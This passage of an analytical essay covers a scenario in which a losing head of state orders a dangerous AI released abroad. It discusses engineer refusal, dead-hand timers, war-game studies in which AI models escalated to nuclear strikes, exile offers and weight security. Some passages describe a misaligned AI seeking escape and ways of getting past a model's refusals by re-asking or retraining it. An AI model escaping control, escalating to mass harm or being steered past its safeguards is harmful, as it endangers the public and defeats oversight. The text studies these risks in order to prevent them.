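Speer was the main witness to his own resistance, and writers largely accepted his account for decades. Times Higher Education's *Smooth cog in Nazi machine*, a review of Joachim Fest's biography, praises the "almost reckless courage" with which Speer set out to save Germany from destruction.

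Later biographers have been much harsher on Speer. History Today's *Speer* says Martin Kitchen's biography thoroughly demolishes the Speer myth. Seelow (2018), in *Demystifying Hitler's Favorite Architect*, reviews a biography by Magnus Brechtken that draws on years of archival research. According to Seelow, Brechtken showed that Speer's refusal of the Nero order was one of several dubious stories Speer spread after the war, and that Speer had used former employees to fabricate alibis.

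The surviving documents support a more modest version of the story, in which Speer seems to have had a real part in changing the decree. He wrote to Hitler on 29 March, begging him not to take a step so destructive to the nation. The letter deserves some caution because Speer later used it as one of his own exhibits at Nuremberg. But the German federal archives also list orders of 30 March and 7 April that amended the decree, with handwritten corrections by both Hitler and Speer.

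Speer's reasons are less clear. *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (Schwendemann, 2003) drew attention to a forgotten memorandum that he wrote on 18 March, the day before the decree. The memorandum, which the article's title quotes, suggests that Speer wanted to fight on. If so, he had military reasons to keep factories and railways working.

Speer's position is more relevant to the president's engineers than his motives. He had shown little conscience in serving Hitler for years and exploiting slave labour on a huge scale, but he was 40 and expected to outlive the regime. Engineers with the same expectation have a reason to obstruct the president, whatever their politics.

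### From thousands of hands to a few

Partial disobedience could save much of Germany. If half the commanders ignored Hitler's decree, roughly half the bridges and factories would survive. But an AI has to get out only once, so a single obedient engineer may be enough to carry out the order.

The effect of one refusal depends on how the engineers divide the work. The table compares a system that any one engineer can release with one that requires all of them to take part, assuming that each engineer has a 50% chance of obeying and decides independently.

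| Number of engineers | Chance of release if any one can do it | Chance of release if all must take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 13% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

Real engineers would not decide independently. One refusal might encourage others to refuse, or the president might have the first to refuse shot in front of the rest. A ruler with the dark traits described earlier may also have spent years replacing people who say no, so the chance that each engineer obeys could be well above one half.

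They would also have less time than Germany's commanders, who could delay for weeks. If the model's weights fill two terabytes, a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send a copy abroad in about four and a half hours.

The engineers' best hope may be to pretend to obey. They could send damaged files, or connect the AI to a closed network that imitates the internet. A president with no technical training could not easily tell whether the release was real, whereas anyone could see that a bridge ordered destroyed was still standing. The trick would fail if a loyal expert checked the work, or if the AI noticed and told the president.

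The invaders can also appeal to the engineers directly. In March 2003 President George W. Bush publicly told Iraqi soldiers not to obey any order to use weapons of mass destruction, and warned that following orders would be no defence. A threat like this is more likely to deter engineers than a leader who expects to be executed, because they have more to lose. Offering immunity and a job to anyone who keeps the AI locked up might work even better. But the invaders can make such an offer only if they know the AI exists and can reach the people who run it.

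### Automating the order

A president who distrusts the engineers may try to release the AI without them, for example by setting up a timer that releases it unless the president resets the timer every morning. Nobody could then refuse on the day. The Soviet "dead hand", also known as Perimeter, still relied on a person who could refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the system monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official.

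Leaders have a reason to want such a device even if they never intend to use it. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and the general public about a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they help Estonia. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

Automation does not eliminate the chance of refusal, because somebody has to build the timer. The president can make the builders more likely to agree by telling them that it is a deterrent and will never go off. But they have months to think about it, and they can leave a fault in it or tell a foreign government. Anyone who later learns how it works may be able to disable it. A timer therefore protects the president less against sabotage planned over months than against a last-minute mutiny.

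### Would an AI refuse?

The president could instead have another AI do the engineers' work. That AI might refuse, because developers train their models to reject harmful requests. There is some evidence about how AI models behave when they have to decide a country's fate themselves.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The two powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

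In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time, and whoever gained enough territory won.

Eight of the options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

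The games with a deadline are the most relevant to a leader about to lose. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it was far more aggressive and won six out of eight. On the last turn of a game it was losing, it chose a limited nuclear strike, reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". The strike, an example of gambling for resurrection, won it the game.

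GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser step that a random accident built into the rules turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose all-out war once. In another game it threatened to destroy the enemy's cities and said that "we either win together or perish together". Gemini was using this threat to demand that its opponent stop fighting, even though it sounds like spite.

### What the 95 per cent measures

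Accounts of the study disagree about what its most quoted figure, 95 per cent, measures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear signalling, meaning threats and alerts. But the same page quotes Payne as saying that there was tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, and TechSpot reported that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them.

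Payne reports that both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of his 21 games, and that at least one side reached the level he labels tactical use in 95 per cent. Each percentage must correspond to 20 games. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

But the label "tactical use" is misleading. Payne gave each option a score and counted everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards as use. Two of the higher-scoring options are only threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning before doing so. A model that went straight to one of these would have counted as using nuclear weapons without firing any, so fewer than 20 games may have included an actual strike.

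### Why a game is weak evidence about an order

The models played a game whose rules favoured escalation, because the side that took the more extreme step usually gained territory. Some of the instructions also encouraged it. One scenario stated that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and another that "all options must be considered". A player who refuses to surrender under such rules may simply be trying to win. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to be confident about every finding, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested.

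More importantly, the models played leaders, so none of them had to decide whether to obey a president's order. A model might fight hard as the leader of an imaginary country and still refuse to help a real country commit a massacre.

The incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence because they involved real targets, though nobody had ordered the models to harm real people. As described earlier, Anthropic's models sometimes recognised that an attack would harm real people, but this did not reliably stop them.

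A model's refusal would also be easier to get around than a person's. The president's staff could start a new session, with no record of the refusal, and ask again in different words, whereas an engineer would remember the first request and might refuse more firmly the second time. If a model refused 95 per cent of the time and each attempt was independent, 20 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. The staff could also retrain the model to obey or download one without safeguards.

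The AI in the data centre is the least likely to refuse the order. If it is misaligned and wants to escape, the order lets it. If it would turn down its freedom to protect people abroad, the engineers were wrong about it, and releasing it would be less dangerous than they feared. An AI's refusal would therefore help most if the president needed a second AI to do the engineers' work and had no time to retrain it.

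### What a defeated leader has left to lose

If nobody refuses, the remaining hope is that the president changes their mind, which depends partly on what the victors offer. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) explains the length of wars by what leaders expect to happen to them afterwards. He argues that democratic leaders and dictators both withdraw quickly from a war they are not winning, democratic leaders to satisfy the public and dictators to avoid being overthrown by their enemies at home. The leaders who fight on in the hope of winning tend to run mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no say. They can expect prison, exile or death after a moderate defeat as well as a crushing one, so fighting on adds little to their personal danger.

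On this argument, dictators can usually settle a war early and keep power. With an enemy army two days from the capital, it is too late for the president of the invented country to do that. By then, even a dictator would have as little to lose as the leaders who Goemans expects will gamble.

Exile used to be the usual escape for defeated leaders. In *The Justice Dilemma*, the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric recalls that Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii in 1986 and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti fled to the French Riviera the same year. Muammar Gaddafi faced a similar choice in 2011 and stayed in Libya, where rebels killed him.

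Krcmaric thinks that international justice explains much of the change. In 1998 governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Chile's former ruler Augusto Pinochet in London, the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes. Since then, leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go into exile, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*. Krcmaric argues in *The Price of Justice* that such leaders now cling to power and take big risks in the hope of recovering, when they would once have fled.

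The same change may prevent some atrocities. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, points out that a leader who knows that abuses will close off exile has a reason not to order them. He calls this a justice dilemma because the threat of prosecution also prolongs wars once a leader has committed atrocities.

A ruler can still find refuge with a government that is strong enough to ignore foreign courts. The OpenGlobalRights article lists Bashar al-Assad among the rulers who preferred to cling to power, but he fled to Russia in December 2024.

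### Why threats stop working

In the condition for release worked out earlier, *k* is the extra loss from a failed attempt. It is zero for a president who will hang whether or not they surrender, so threats of further punishment make no difference. With a 10 per cent chance of victory and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, that president needs an enmity of only 0.67 to give the order.

If the victors offer an exile that is worth 0.2 more to the president than being hanged, defeat becomes less bad, and an enmity of 0.8 falls to 0.6. The president also has 0.2 to lose if the release fails, which raises the required enmity from 0.67 to 1.13. A president who would have released the AI before the offer would now keep it locked up.

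The victors can therefore deter a defeated leader with punishment only if they are willing to spare one who surrenders and can make that promise believable. Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Many people in West Africa had good reason to welcome this outcome, but other rulers also learned from it that exile may not last.

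### Objections to offering exile

One objection is that exile denies justice to the leader's victims. The Foreign Service Journal (2021), in a review of Krcmaric's book, accepts that prosecutions can prolong civil wars but argues that this is no reason to give up accountability. It adds that the longer wars may be less violent. The argument is strong for ordinary wars, where the harm from another month of fighting is limited. It is weaker when the leader could release an AI that nobody can bring back under control, although a small chance of such a disaster does not justify pardoning every ruler with a powerful computer.

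Offering exile could also reward threats. If the president escapes trial because of the AI, other rulers will notice that a dangerous AI is worth having. The victors could reduce this problem by offering the same terms to every leader who surrenders early, with or without an AI, but they would then spare many more people who deserve punishment.

A leader with an AI can also keep threatening to release it after going into exile, because nobody can prove that the leader has not hidden a copy. Inspectors dismantling a chemical weapons stockpile need specialised equipment, but they can count the shells. The victors might have to keep the former ruler content for life, and the host country might one day inherit any hidden copy.

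Finally, exile does little to deter someone who wants the victors' ruin more than anything else. Consider a president with no hope of victory, a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster and an enmity of 2. The offer of exile lowers the enmity to 1.8, but the president still gives the order because releasing the AI requires only 1.47. The offer works best on leaders who are frightened or gambling. The record of defeated rulers suggests that such leaders are more common than purely vengeful ones, so the offer could still prevent most releases.

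### Measures taken beforehand

By the time an army is two days from the capital, most of the choices that matter have already been made. Governments could make the order harder to carry out by arranging in advance who controls the AI.

**Shared authority.** A government could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several people, so that no one could unlock them alone. If five engineers each have an even chance of obeying, the chance of release falls from 97 per cent when any one of them can release the weights to 3 per cent when all five must cooperate (the middle and right-hand columns of the earlier table). Japan's plan to spread plague in California needed General Umezu's approval, and his veto in March 1945 at least delayed it.

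Keyholders offer less protection if the leader can arrest and replace them, so some would have to be beyond the leader's reach, perhaps abroad. Few governments at war would accept that. A computer also usually has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so anyone who controls a running system may be able to copy the weights without the key.

The AI should be easy to delete as well as hard to release. If each of the five keyholders could erase every copy alone, any one of them who refused the order could also end the danger altogether. But a spy or a frightened employee could then destroy a very expensive system, so a government might prefer not to allow it.

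**Secured weights.** Better security would stop thieves and reckless employees from taking the file. It could also delay a release ordered by the president. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had limited how quickly data could leave the systems holding its most sensitive weights. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, the two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to send, far longer than the president has.

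But most security measures protect the owner from everybody else, and here the danger comes from the owner. The president can order the engineers to lift the limit, or have the file flown out of the country on a drive. Security would help more if the president's government had to steal the AI from a foreign company, because it could stop the theft. Controls on computers abroad would also help by making the copies harder to run.

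**Lower enmity.** The promise of a generous peace can restrain a frightened leader, but it is much less effective on one who hates the victor. It works better as a settled policy than as a message sent during the final assault, because a leader who has watched the capital burn will doubt it. It also limits what the victor can demand, which is a serious drawback for a country that was attacked first.

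### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to discuss some of these dangers. They held their first dialogue on AI shortly before a summit in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the summit they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. It was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

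Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation and called this very important, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

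A rule requiring a human decision is meant to prevent machines from acting without people, so it would not stop the president from deliberately ordering an AI's release. It could discourage a timer that releases an AI after its owner's death, if governments counted that as a military operation.

The communication channel would be more useful, though mostly after a release. Washington and Beijing could use it to check suspicious messages, which would make the catalytic war that Panda describes less likely. They could also warn each other about copies on their networks and coordinate the search for them. But the agreement is only between the United States and China, and the president leads a different country. Unless other governments join, the six that find copies of the AI on their territory may have nobody to contact.
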